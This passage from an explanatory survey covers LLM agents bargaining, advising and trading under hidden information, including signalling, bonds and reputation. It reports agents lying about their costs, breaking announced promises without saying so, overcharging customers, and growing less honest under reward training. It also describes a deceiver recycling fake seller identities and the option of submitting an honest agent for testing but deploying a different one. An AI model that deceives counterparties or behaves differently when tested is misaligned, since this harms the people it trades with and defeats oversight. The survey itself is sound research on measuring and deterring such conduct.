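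Full disclosure had its most consistent effect in auctions, where it lowered total gains for nine of the ten models. The agents' prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, and those pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gain. But sellers set their asks further above their costs and, for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, buyers set their bids further below their values, so many bids fell short of the asks. Game theory suggests this happens because, when both sides know that a good costs the seller 20 and is worth 80 to the buyer, any price in between can be an equilibrium, and agents that submit a single price without talking have no way to settle on one. The losses were largest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. All six pairings of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tested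 also did worse with full disclosure in auctions, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

The effect of sharing exact values also depended on who received them. In auctions, giving them only to buyers reduced the sellers' share for all four models tested, and giving them only to sellers increased it. In a version of the trade market, a third copy of the model received the values, proposed a trade that would maximize the total gain, and let each side accept or reject it. With exact values, this mediator came close to the maximum, whereas agents negotiating directly did better with rankings than with exact values. The mediator also had a different goal and different rules, which limits the comparison, but the results suggest that a valuation can be useful when a mediator has it and harmful when the other side does.

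All the main runs used low reasoning effort, and the error estimates cover variation between markets but not between repeated runs of the same model. The markets were small and deliberately chosen; each bargaining condition, for example, had 30 negotiations per model. The results for one model are therefore weak evidence of how its successor will behave, and a designer would do better to repeat the test with the models and rules they plan to use.

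A deeper limit is that the experimenters supplied the information in the agents' instructions, and it was always true and free. The coarse message in bargaining even said that a verifier had confirmed it. No agent had to decide whether to show evidence or believe it, so the experiments don't test unravelling or credibility. The agents' conversations were less dependable. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although its private notes put the profit at 2.6. The buyer, who valued the item at 26.6, wrote that the seller's cost was probably above 25, and the talks ended without a sale.

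## Testing whether an agent's unsupported word can be believed

Most of what negotiating agents tell each other is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't check. One example is the Claude Sonnet 5 seller's claim that a profitable offer was below its cost. Cheap talk can still be informative, and how informative it is depends mainly on what the sender would gain if the receiver believed something false.

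### When free messages are informative

Suppose the bakery has bought the van and asks a garage's agent how much repair work it needs. The true cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, and only the garage knows it. The bakery wants to spend that amount. The garage wants the bakery to spend exactly $1,000 more, because a bigger bill would bring complaints. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what the bakery spends and what that side wants it to spend. Measured in units of $10,000, this is the textbook case of a model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, with a bias, b, of 0.1.

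If the bakery believed every figure, a garage that found $3,000 of work would report $4,000. If the bakery expected this, it would subtract $1,000, and the garage would then report $5,000. The bakery therefore cannot learn the exact figure in any equilibrium.

The bakery can believe a vaguer report. Suppose the garage says only "minor" or "major", and the bakery takes "minor" to mean less than $3,000 of work and "major" to mean more. The bakery then spends the average for the range, which is $1,500 or $6,500. A garage that finds exactly $3,000 of work wants the bakery to spend $4,000. Both amounts are $2,500 away from that, so the garage is indifferent between the two words. If it finds less work, it prefers "minor", and if it finds more, it prefers "major". The garage would still like to exaggerate slightly, but it can't do so with only these two words.

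The number of usable words follows from the same condition. A garage on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between them, and Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, show that each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4b, here $4,000. Ranges of $3,000 and $7,000 fit into $10,000. Three ranges would need more than $0 + $4,000 + $8,000, which is already too much. In general, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At a bias of 0.25, or $2,500, even two messages don't fit, and the bakery learns nothing. (An equilibrium in which the bakery ignores the garage always exists, even without any conflict of interest, because a sender whose messages have no effect has no reason to choose them carefully.)

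With no information, the bakery spends $5,000, and its average squared error is 1/12, or 0.083. The two-word report cuts that by 63%, to 0.031. If the garage could commit to reporting the exact figure, the bakery's loss would fall to zero and the garage's would fall from 0.041 to 0.010, so the garage loses money because it is tempted to exaggerate.

A seller's claims about quality are less credible than the garage's advice. The garage wants the bakery to overspend only up to a point, but someone selling a van always gains when the buyer thinks the van is better. That is why talk alone could not fix the lemons market.

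### Talk as a way to coordinate

Free messages are more useful when the parties mainly need to do the same thing. Suppose two agents must hand over the van at either the depot or the bakery. Each gets 2 if they meet at its own premises, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they go to different places. Without messages, there is an equilibrium in which each picks its own premises with probability 2/3. They then meet only 4/9 of the time, and each averages 2/3. If one agent announces a place first, they can both go there, and even the agent that has to travel gets 1. The speaker has no reason to lie about where it is going, because it would get 0 if the other agent went to the wrong place.

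In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. A player who plans to defect still wants the other to cooperate, so a promise to cooperate isn't credible if they play only once.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested unsupported talk with four small open models in four two-player games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a game in which cooperating is always best. Pairs played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be, and in half of the matches each agent sent one sentence before every move. Messages cut the rate at which agents switched moves between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. The share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 per round on a scale from 0 to 5. Much of the fall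 in switching came from Qwen and Granite, which changed their move in over 90% of rounds without messages; the other two models changed far less.

Larger models gave less encouraging results. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3 in the same four types of game. Some agents could write in English, while others could send only ten numbers with no agreed meaning. The numbers agents chose were far from random and often repeated figures from the payoff table. In single-round games, receivers' moves depended on numbers chosen by another agent but not on random numbers inserted by the researchers. However, messages raised cooperation for some models and lowered it for others, with no pattern that would predict their effect in a new case.

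The two experiments differ in ways that matter in theory. Buscemi and colleagues' agents knew when the game would end, which removes the usual reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and were instructed to be either cooperative or selfish. The practical lesson for people who monitor agents is to look for structure in the messages themselves, because it appeared in all four of Buscemi and colleagues' models. Neither experiment gave agents private facts to be honest about, so the results apply only to stated plans.

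### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in the garage's position. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent one short message. The researchers repeated this for 200 numbers at each of five bias levels and under several prompts. They scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the required format.

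| Bias | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than theory allows, but they were not honest in the ordinary sense, because they typically stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who takes the reports at face value does what the sender wants, but one who has seen enough of them can subtract the bias and recover the truth.

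Asking for honesty, or telling the model to maximize its own payoff, made almost no difference. Nor was the equilibrium too hard for the newer models. When the prompt gave the right number of ranges, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct one in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four older models almost never did. (GPT-5.5 may have been reproducing a formula for whatever number it received.)

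However, using the equilibrium's vague ranges raised the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 conditions. Constant exaggeration would not have helped either, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages and corrected for it. The experiment therefore shows how these models report when they have little to gain from hiding the truth, but provides little evidence about negotiations in which they have a lot to gain.

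### Haggling over a price

Bargainers can gain by misstating their price limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. Each pair used Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer auction, repeated until a sale or for at most six rounds, and the agents sent a message with each offer. Both agents in a pair ran the same model. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's limit exactly or only the range it came from, and ran 80 negotiations per model in each condition.

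GPT-5.2 judged the conversations with access to both agents' true limits. It rated informed agents' honesty from 0, for an outright lie about their own limit, to 4, for helping the other side against their own interest. A score of 1 meant misleading without technically lying, and 2 meant withholding information without misleading. It rated uninformed agents' credulity on a similar scale, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. In each table cell, the first figure covers negotiations where only the seller knew both limits, and the second those where only the buyer did.

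| Model | Honesty of the informed agent | Credulity of the uninformed agent | Share of the possible gain that went to the uninformed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 | 70% / 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 | 69% / 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 | 66% / 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 | 59% / 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 | 58% / 64% |

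The agents reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of negotiations, depending on the model and condition. The setup made agreement easier, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's and the agents could tell this from their instructions. They therefore didn't face the obstacle Myerson and Satterthwaite described, which is doubt about whether any worthwhile deal exists.

The last column shows that the uninformed agent got the larger share in all ten comparisons. This is surprising because an agent that knows the other side's limit ought to be able to hold out for a price close to it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agent drifted towards the other's extreme opening offer. The misleading claims seem to have gained nothing, and the trusting agents did better. Because each model negotiated only with itself, we can't tell whether the same claims would have worked on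 a different model.

Some of the claims were false. When neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer that it could not go below $2.30, and they traded at that price.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to repeat behavior that earned a higher reward. The reward was the agent's share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal, and did not include honesty. When they trained only the buyer, it pushed the price down by 45% of the possible gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. When they trained only the seller, its honesty score fell by 0.44 under one training method and 0.72 under another. Under the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on the average deal. The share of negotiations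 that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points.

Training one model to play both roles led to prices that usually favoured the seller and to fewer deals. The total gain fell by as much as 14% of what was available.

Training barely changed the model's wording. In one negotiation over salt, the model, acting as the seller, wrote that it wanted a fair price for both parties while asking for $7.00. The deal closed at $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17, and the judge gave the seller an honesty score of 0. A monitor that read only the messages would have detected nothing wrong. But the example suggests that the judge penalized greedy offers as well as false statements, so the drop in honesty scores may partly reflect harder bargaining.

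Bergemann and colleagues got a different result from training. They first had Qwen3 models imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger opponent then restored the lost deals but reversed some of the increase in share. They attribute this to their reward, which gave the same score for accepting a bad deal as for walking away from it. The effect of reinforcement learning on negotiators can therefore vary, and whoever trains one should check which behaviour they are rewarding.

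In 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, the model that won the largest share of the gain opened with aggressive offers and then conceded gradually. It also closed the most deals. As buyers, agents that conceded quickly won the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. An opening offer is therefore poor evidence of an agent's limit, even when the agent is willing to settle.

### Contracts and markets

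In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate a supply contract. The buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high or low, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. A buyer that expects high demand has a reason to pretend it expects low demand, since the seller might then accept less money.

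Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the core set of 2,160, where each model negotiated with itself, agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After the penalty for delay set in the prompts, they kept only 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. That loss depends on the assumed penalty, and a round between programs may take only seconds.

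A classifier judged that buyers with low demand were trying to prove it in 64.7% of their turns on average, against 21.9% for buyers with high demand. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand buyers in 13.8% of turns. The buyers' orders revealed more about their demand than their messages did. Buyers that made the first offer asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, close to the most profitable quantities of 80 and 40. Orders are more credible than unsupported statements because a buyer that orders too little loses sales. A seller's agent should therefore give more weight to the quantity ordered than to the buyer's explanation.

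The weakest third of the models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle third and none for the strongest. This looks more like bad arithmetic than successful deception. Two older models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for most of the cases, and in 109 of 138 the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A short program that calculates expected profit before the agent signs would catch these errors, whatever the other side said.

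Words affected how the buyer and seller split the money, but not in a consistent direction. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, while the seller's share rose with two of Google's models.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded real goods for the participants. Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. The agents then posted listings and haggled in four parallel Slack channels, two using only Claude Opus and two mixing it with the smaller Claude Haiku. Participants swapped the goods in person. *Project Deal* did not test whether the agents told the truth, but Liang and Xu report that the stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. In their own experiment, that advantage held between two OpenAI models but not between companies,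 where Alibaba's strongest model was the weakest seller.

Advice about services is harder to judge than a price, because the customer may never learn what they needed. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built a market of four experts and four customers, all running GPT-5.1. A customer's problem is equally likely to be big or small. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead stay out of the market and earn 1.6.

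In single-round markets without rules, experts who had no stated goal or were told to maximize their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Erlei and Meub nearly eliminated this by telling experts to care about fairness or both sides' total payoff.

Customers were poor at spotting the incentive to cheat. In one version they could see which treatment they had received, so the expert had to charge the matching price. Experts with no stated goal charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, earning 2 on the first and 1 on the second, which gave them a reason to give everyone the cheap treatment. Customers would then have an expected payoff of 1, less than the 1.6 from staying away, yet every customer went to them. When the prices were about 5 and 9, both treatments earned the expert 3, so cheating brought no gain, but no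 customer came. Many of those experts planned to cheat anyway, so the customers were right to stay away, but they apparently did so because of the price. Over 16 rounds without rules, falling prices drew in nearly all customers, and the experts with no stated goal or a selfish one mostly kept cheating them.

### Broken promises

An agent can also mislead others about what it will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a move in a game, showed it the other players' announcements and asked for its actual move. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

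That figure is easy to misread because the researchers assigned the announcements, including foolish ones. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, and an agent might have announced a visit on a night when everyone else had too. Staying at home then helps the agent and harms nobody. The models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when doing so would help the agent and harm nobody, and 38.4% of the time when it would help the agent at the group's expense. The second figure is more worrying for a trading partner, although the agents had not chosen to make those promises either.

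The models usually did not acknowledge in their explanations that they were breaking a promise. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for words such as "lie" or "betray" would therefore miss most of these cases, even if the written reasoning is accurate.

### Why the studies disagree

These experiments seem to disagree about how honest models are, partly because they define honesty differently. In some, models reveal nearly everything, while in others they mislead in most negotiations or break more than half of their promises. If a model always reports the true value plus 0.12, every report is false, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues count the reports as highly informative because a receiver can correct them. A judge using Miceli-Barone and colleagues' scale would probably mark them as false claims. A designer should decide which measure matters, since a buyer's agent with a long record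 of a seller's claims can correct for a constant exaggeration, but a customer who deals with the seller once can't.

The incentives also differ. The sender in the advice experiment gained nothing by being vague, but a seller who reveals the lowest price it will accept may lose most of the gain from the sale.

Prompts affect honesty much more in some experiments than in others. Erlei and Meub changed the expert's objective, and the cheating nearly stopped. Hasani Balyani and colleagues kept the payoffs the same and added a request for honesty, which changed little. This suggests that an agent's objective is a better guide to its honesty than an instruction to be truthful. Permission to lie may still have an effect. In the resource-sharing game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents made false declarations without encouragement, and made more when the prompt explicitly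 allowed deception.

Scores from a single judge model also need some caution. GPT-5.2 rated conversations in which it had been a negotiator. Small differences between models, such as 1.04 against 1.13, could also easily depend on the judge.

Finally, results for one model are a poor guide to another. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction designed so that bidding one's true value is always best. One model bid exactly its value in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. Ability in one role doesn't carry over to another either. *Verification Required* (2026) found that the models best at persuading others tended to be poor at judging what others told them. It also found that requiring disclosure stopped most fabrication but led senders to omit unfavourable facts instead.

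### A test for a particular agent

A designer can do better than rely on published averages by first estimating what the sender would gain from a lie. For each possible truth, the designer finds the claim that would benefit the sender most if the receiver believed it, then compares that benefit with what the sender gets from telling the truth. An agent that announces where it will hand over the van gains nothing by lying, so its word is good enough. An owner who exaggerates a van's quality gains from every extra dollar the buyer is willing to pay, so the buyer should give the claim no weight without evidence. The garage is in between, and the formula for N gives a rough idea of how finely its reports can distinguish between repair bills.

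The second step is to measure what the agent does. The bakery could test a copy of the garage's agent on 200 invented vans with known repair costs and plot the costs it reports against the true ones. Fitting a straight line gives a slope, which shows how much the reported cost changes when the true cost changes, and a constant, which shows how much the agent adds whatever the true cost is.

| Pattern in the test | How to use the agent's reports |
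|---|---|
| Slope near 1, constant near 0, little scatter | Take the figure as it is |
| Slope near 1, with a steady constant | Subtract the constant |
| Only a few different messages | Replace each with the average truth behind it |
| Slope near 0 and no other pattern | Ignore them |

The share of the bakery's squared error that the reports remove measures how useful they are. If the error falls from 0.083 to 0.031, the reports are as useful as those in the two-word equilibrium. It's best to calculate this share on vans that were not used to fit the line.

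The test should include cases where the agent gains nothing by lying. If its figures are still wrong in those cases, as with the less exact bidder in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction, the cause is probably poor calculation rather than an incentive to lie. The test should then raise the stakes towards those of the real deal, since an agent that is truthful about a $10 repair may not be truthful about a $5,000 one. If none of 200 independent reports is false, the true rate of false reports is probably below 1.5%, but only for cases like those tested.

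Someone also has to read the raw messages, because scoring software can misread them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' original software took the first number in each message as the report, so it read "Interval 7" as the value 7. In one condition it scored GPT-5.5's messages at 0.17, although 80% of them named a correct range. The corrected score was 0.54. The record should also include offers, because the trained salt seller's prices changed while its language stayed polite.

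The results apply only to the version of the agent and the instructions that the bakery tested. If the garage learns that the bakery subtracts $1,000 from every report, it can tell its agent to add $2,000. It can also submit a truthful agent for the test and use a different one for the deal.

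## Making a false claim expensive: signals, bonds and reputation

Instead of testing the garage's agent, the bakery could ask it for something too expensive for a bad agent to give. A costly signal is an action that conveys information because it costs more for anyone whose claim about themselves would be false.

### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence published the standard model in 1973, with education as the signal. Suppose a low-type worker is worth 1 to an employer and a high-type worker is worth 2. Employers can't tell the two apart, so they pay each worker what they expect that worker to be worth. Before applying, a worker can complete a course of size e that teaches nothing useful. The course costs a low type e but a high type only e/2, because the high type finds studying easier.

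Now suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has completed a course of size e, and 1 to everyone else. Completing the course raises a worker's pay by 1. A low type will not take the course if e is at least 1, and a high type will take it if e/2 is at most 1, which means e is at most 2. If e is between 1 and 2, only high types take the course, so employers are right to pay as they do. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently and so reveal themselves.

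The result depends on the single-crossing condition, which is that each extra unit of the signal costs the high type less than it costs the low type. If the course cost both types e, a requirement that deterred the low type would deter the high type too. The shortest course that deters only the low type has length 1, which leaves high types with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A longer course would cost them more without giving employers any more information.

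### Why pooling can persist

Suppose half of the workers are low types and nobody takes the course. Employers then pay everyone the average, 1.5. If they assume that a worker who did take the course would be no better than average, nobody has a reason to take it, and employers never see evidence against their assumption. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the types act alike. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that pooling and separating equilibria can coexist in this kind of game unless a further rule restricts what employers may believe.

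The best-known rule is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this rule, employers who see an unexpected signal consider only the types of worker who could gain by sending it. Suppose everyone is earning 1.5 and one worker takes a course of size 0.8. An employer would pay at most 2, which would leave a low type with 1.2 and a high type with 1.6. Only a high type could gain, so employers should pay this worker 2. Other high types then have a reason to take the course, and the pooling equilibrium breaks down. The same reasoning rules out separating equilibria with a requirement above 1, because a low type would never take a course even slightly larger than 1.

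*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) discusses the Stiglitz critique of the intuitive criterion. If only 1% of workers are low types, pooling pays everyone 1.99, while separation leaves high types with 1.5 and low types with 1. Everyone prefers pooling, but the intuitive criterion rejects it however rare the low types are. A marketplace that demands expensive proof from every agent to keep out a few bad ones can likewise leave all of them worse off.

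Screening reverses the order of moves. The uninformed side goes first and offers a menu, such as "pay of 1 with no course, or pay of 2 with a course of size 1", and each worker's choice reveals its type. The employer can set the requirement at the lowest level that still separates the types, and nobody has to interpret unexpected signals. But competition can make the menu unstable. If fewer than half of the workers are low types, a rival can offer everyone slightly more than 1.5 with no course, attract both types and still make a profit. Another rival can then attract the high types with a short course and higher pay. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976, for insurance, that such offers may never become stable. A marketplace that sets one menu for all its members avoids this problem.

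### When AI makes a signal cheap

A signal can still work after it becomes cheaper. If software cut the cost of Spence's course by 90% for both types, any requirement between 10 and 20 would separate them as well as one between 1 and 2 did. The signal fails if the software also removes the difference in cost between the types, or if the signal can't be made large enough to offset the lower cost. Job-application letters have both problems. A letter can't be more than fully tailored to a job, and a language model can tailor one for a weak applicant about as easily as for a strong one.

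In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal with each bid for a short online job. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job post, and lowered the score if the worker had copied the text from another application. They used click records to measure how long each worker took to apply after opening the post.

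Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application sent better-tailored proposals, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same worker. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs that paid $30 to $250. By spring 2024, the equivalent cut was about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less time, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job.

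Galdin and Silbert then fitted a Spence-style model to the data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market with no written signals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the total gain to workers and employers fell by 1%. Strong workers lost out partly because they tended to ask for more money, and price was now most of what employers could see. The simulation removed the signal completely, whereas employers in the real market still gave tailored proposals some weight.

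The platform launched its AI tool in April 2023, only for paying members, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from the months before and after. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between letter and job post, and compared how it changed among workers who gained access and those who did not. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers whose earlier letters had been poorly tailored improved most.

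Across the whole market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the platform's reputation score rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. The 52% figure compares the market before and after the tool's release, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so the tool may not be the whole cause. The two studies also cover the same platform, so they are not fully independent.

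*Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most. These applicants didn't get more interviews as a result, because the gains were in standardized passages that mattered less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

An agent that writes a detailed, courteous proposal shows very little about its principal, because every other agent can do the same. The shift towards reputation scores on Freelancer.com puts newcomers at a disadvantage, since they have no score to show.

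### Bonds

With a bond, an agent backs its claim by risking money instead of spending effort. Suppose the bakery hires agents to book its deliveries. A reliable agent fails on 2% of jobs and an unreliable one on 20%. Being trusted with a job is worth $10 to either. The bakery trusts only agents that deposit a bond, which they forfeit if the job fails.

A bond of size B costs the reliable agent 0.02B on average and the unreliable one 0.2B. The unreliable agent stays away if 0.2B is more than $10, so B must be above $50. The reliable agent takes part if 0.02B is less than $10, so B must be below $500. Any bond between $50 and $500 therefore keeps out only the unreliable agent. At $60, the reliable agent expects to lose $1.20 per job and the unreliable one $12. The bond satisfies the single-crossing condition because the agents differ in how often they fail, which a better writing tool doesn't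 change. It also wastes less than Spence's course, since a forfeited bond goes to someone else instead of disappearing.

A bond can take forms other than cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents deposit computing resources, such as hours of processor time, and lose them if they break a contract, though it leaves the detailed rules to later work.

The range from $50 to $500 assumes that locking up money costs nothing and that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. The table shows how the range narrows without these assumptions. The imperfect judge wrongly blames the agent for 5% of successful jobs and misses 40% of failures.

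| Situation | Reliable agent's average cost, per $100 of bond | Unreliable agent's average cost, per $100 of bond | Bonds that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 | $20 | $50 to $500 |
| Imperfect judge | $6.10 | $16 | $62.50 to $164 |
| Reliable agent pays 10% per job to borrow the bond | $12 | $20 | $50 to $83 |
| Reliable agent pays 18% per job to borrow the bond | $20 | $20 | None |

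In the last two rows, the unreliable agent is rich and pays nothing to lock up its money. As the reliable agent's borrowing cost rises, the bond increasingly selects for wealth instead of reliability, and at 18% it no longer separates the two agents. A guarantor that has inspected the poorer agent could post the bond for it, which leaves the judgment of reliability to someone better able to make it.

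Disputes get worse if the bakery, as the customer, receives the forfeited bond, because it then gains by reporting failures that did not happen. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing groups of agents, splits forfeited stakes equally between a common treasury and an insurance pool. This removes the customer's motive to lie, but a customer who was cheated has to seek compensation from the pool.

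Another remedy is to penalize an agent only for complaints beyond the number an honest agent would normally receive. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market where language-model merchants write product listings and the platform sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. A flat penalty for every complaint reduced honest sellers' sales by 9%, while a penalty only for complaints above the usual rate did not reduce them at all. This second penalty was also steeper for sellers with high ratings, because Yang and colleagues assumed buyers check trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies.

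A bond that deters carelessness may be too small to deter theft. If the bakery lets a booking agent with a $60 bond handle a $5,000 payment, the agent can take the money and give up the bond. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, derive how large a stake must be to remove the immediate gain from theft. Suppose an agent handles $10,000 a month, earns a 5% fee, could steal 80% of the money, and pays 2% a month on whatever it stakes. With a stake of S, a month of honest work earns $500 − 0.02S and theft earns $8,000 − S. The two are equal when S is about $7,650, more than fifteen times the monthly fee. Locking up that much costs the honest agent $153 a month, almost a third of its fee. Sending the money through the agent in small instalments would reduce how much it can steal, and so reduce the stake it needs.

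### Reputation as a bond built over time

An agent can post a smaller stake if cheating would also lose it future business. Suppose an agent does one job a month, being trusted is still worth $10 a job, and the agent values each month's profit at 90% of the previous month's. Its future jobs are then worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = $90 today. If it would lose all of those jobs by cheating, its reputation works like a $90 bond that it didn't have to borrow money to post.

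Reputation keeps an agent honest only if honest work is profitable. Gatta and colleagues build on models by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) and Carl Shapiro (1983), in which future profits give a seller a reason to maintain quality. If competition pushes prices down to cost, the selling agent has no future profits to lose. A buyer's agent that always picks the cheapest offer may therefore weaken the incentive for honesty that it relies on.

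Gatta and colleagues model an agent whose customers entrust it with more business as its rating rises and its record grows longer. A good record is then worth more to keep, but it also increases how much the agent could steal by betraying all its customers at once, so a high rating alone is a poor reason to raise an agent's spending limit.

#### Cheap new identities

The $90 figure assumes that a cheat loses its reputation for good. If the agent can open a new account for $5 and regain customers' trust after three months, cheating costs it only the $5 and three months' profit, or about $29. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in 2001 as one of "cheap pseudonyms". The usual remedy is to trust newcomers less until they have built a record, which discourages cheats from starting again but also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

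In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated such a cheat. Twelve language-model sellers offered used cars to twelve language-model buyers over 50 rounds, and a single deceiver controlled up to nine of the sellers. The deceiver had only poor cars and advertised them as better. When one identity's rating fell below 0.3 out of 1, the deceiver replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8.

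The deceiver took less than 5% of revenue with three false sellers and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. With nine, bids also fell from about ten to six per round. The ratings were useful evidence, since honest sellers stayed near perfect while false ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use them consistently. Telling buyers to check each listing's price and rating against its description cut the deceiver's share by about 30% in one test. The starting rating of 0.8 made the fraud easier, because each new identity had a higher rating than the one it replaced.

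#### Sybil reviews

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones. It can use the extra accounts to replace an identity with a bad reputation or to give its own agent good ratings. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents' reputations, has been live on Ethereum since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) reports measurements of ratings in such registries on several blockchains. On each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90, so an attacker needs only one fake customer for an agent like that.

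A better rating depends on who is giving the praise. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of buyers and providers from 66 million payments made by agents on 16 blockchains over 157 days. One of its ratings is a maximum flow, which is roughly how much could pass from a particular buyer to a provider through the network of past payments, starting with the providers that this buyer already trusts. Payments among a thousand fake accounts do not widen the links from honest buyers to those accounts. To raise the rating, an attacker has to get money or trust across the boundary between the two groups.

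In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost the attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent in total. Ramji and colleagues found their ratings about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method that recommends whatever similar buyers chose. But the payments totaled only $6.1 million and averaged about nine cents. If a buyer has spent little and then places a much larger order, an attack cost equal to 20% of its past spending offers little protection. New buyers also have no trusted providers to start from.

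#### The last betrayal

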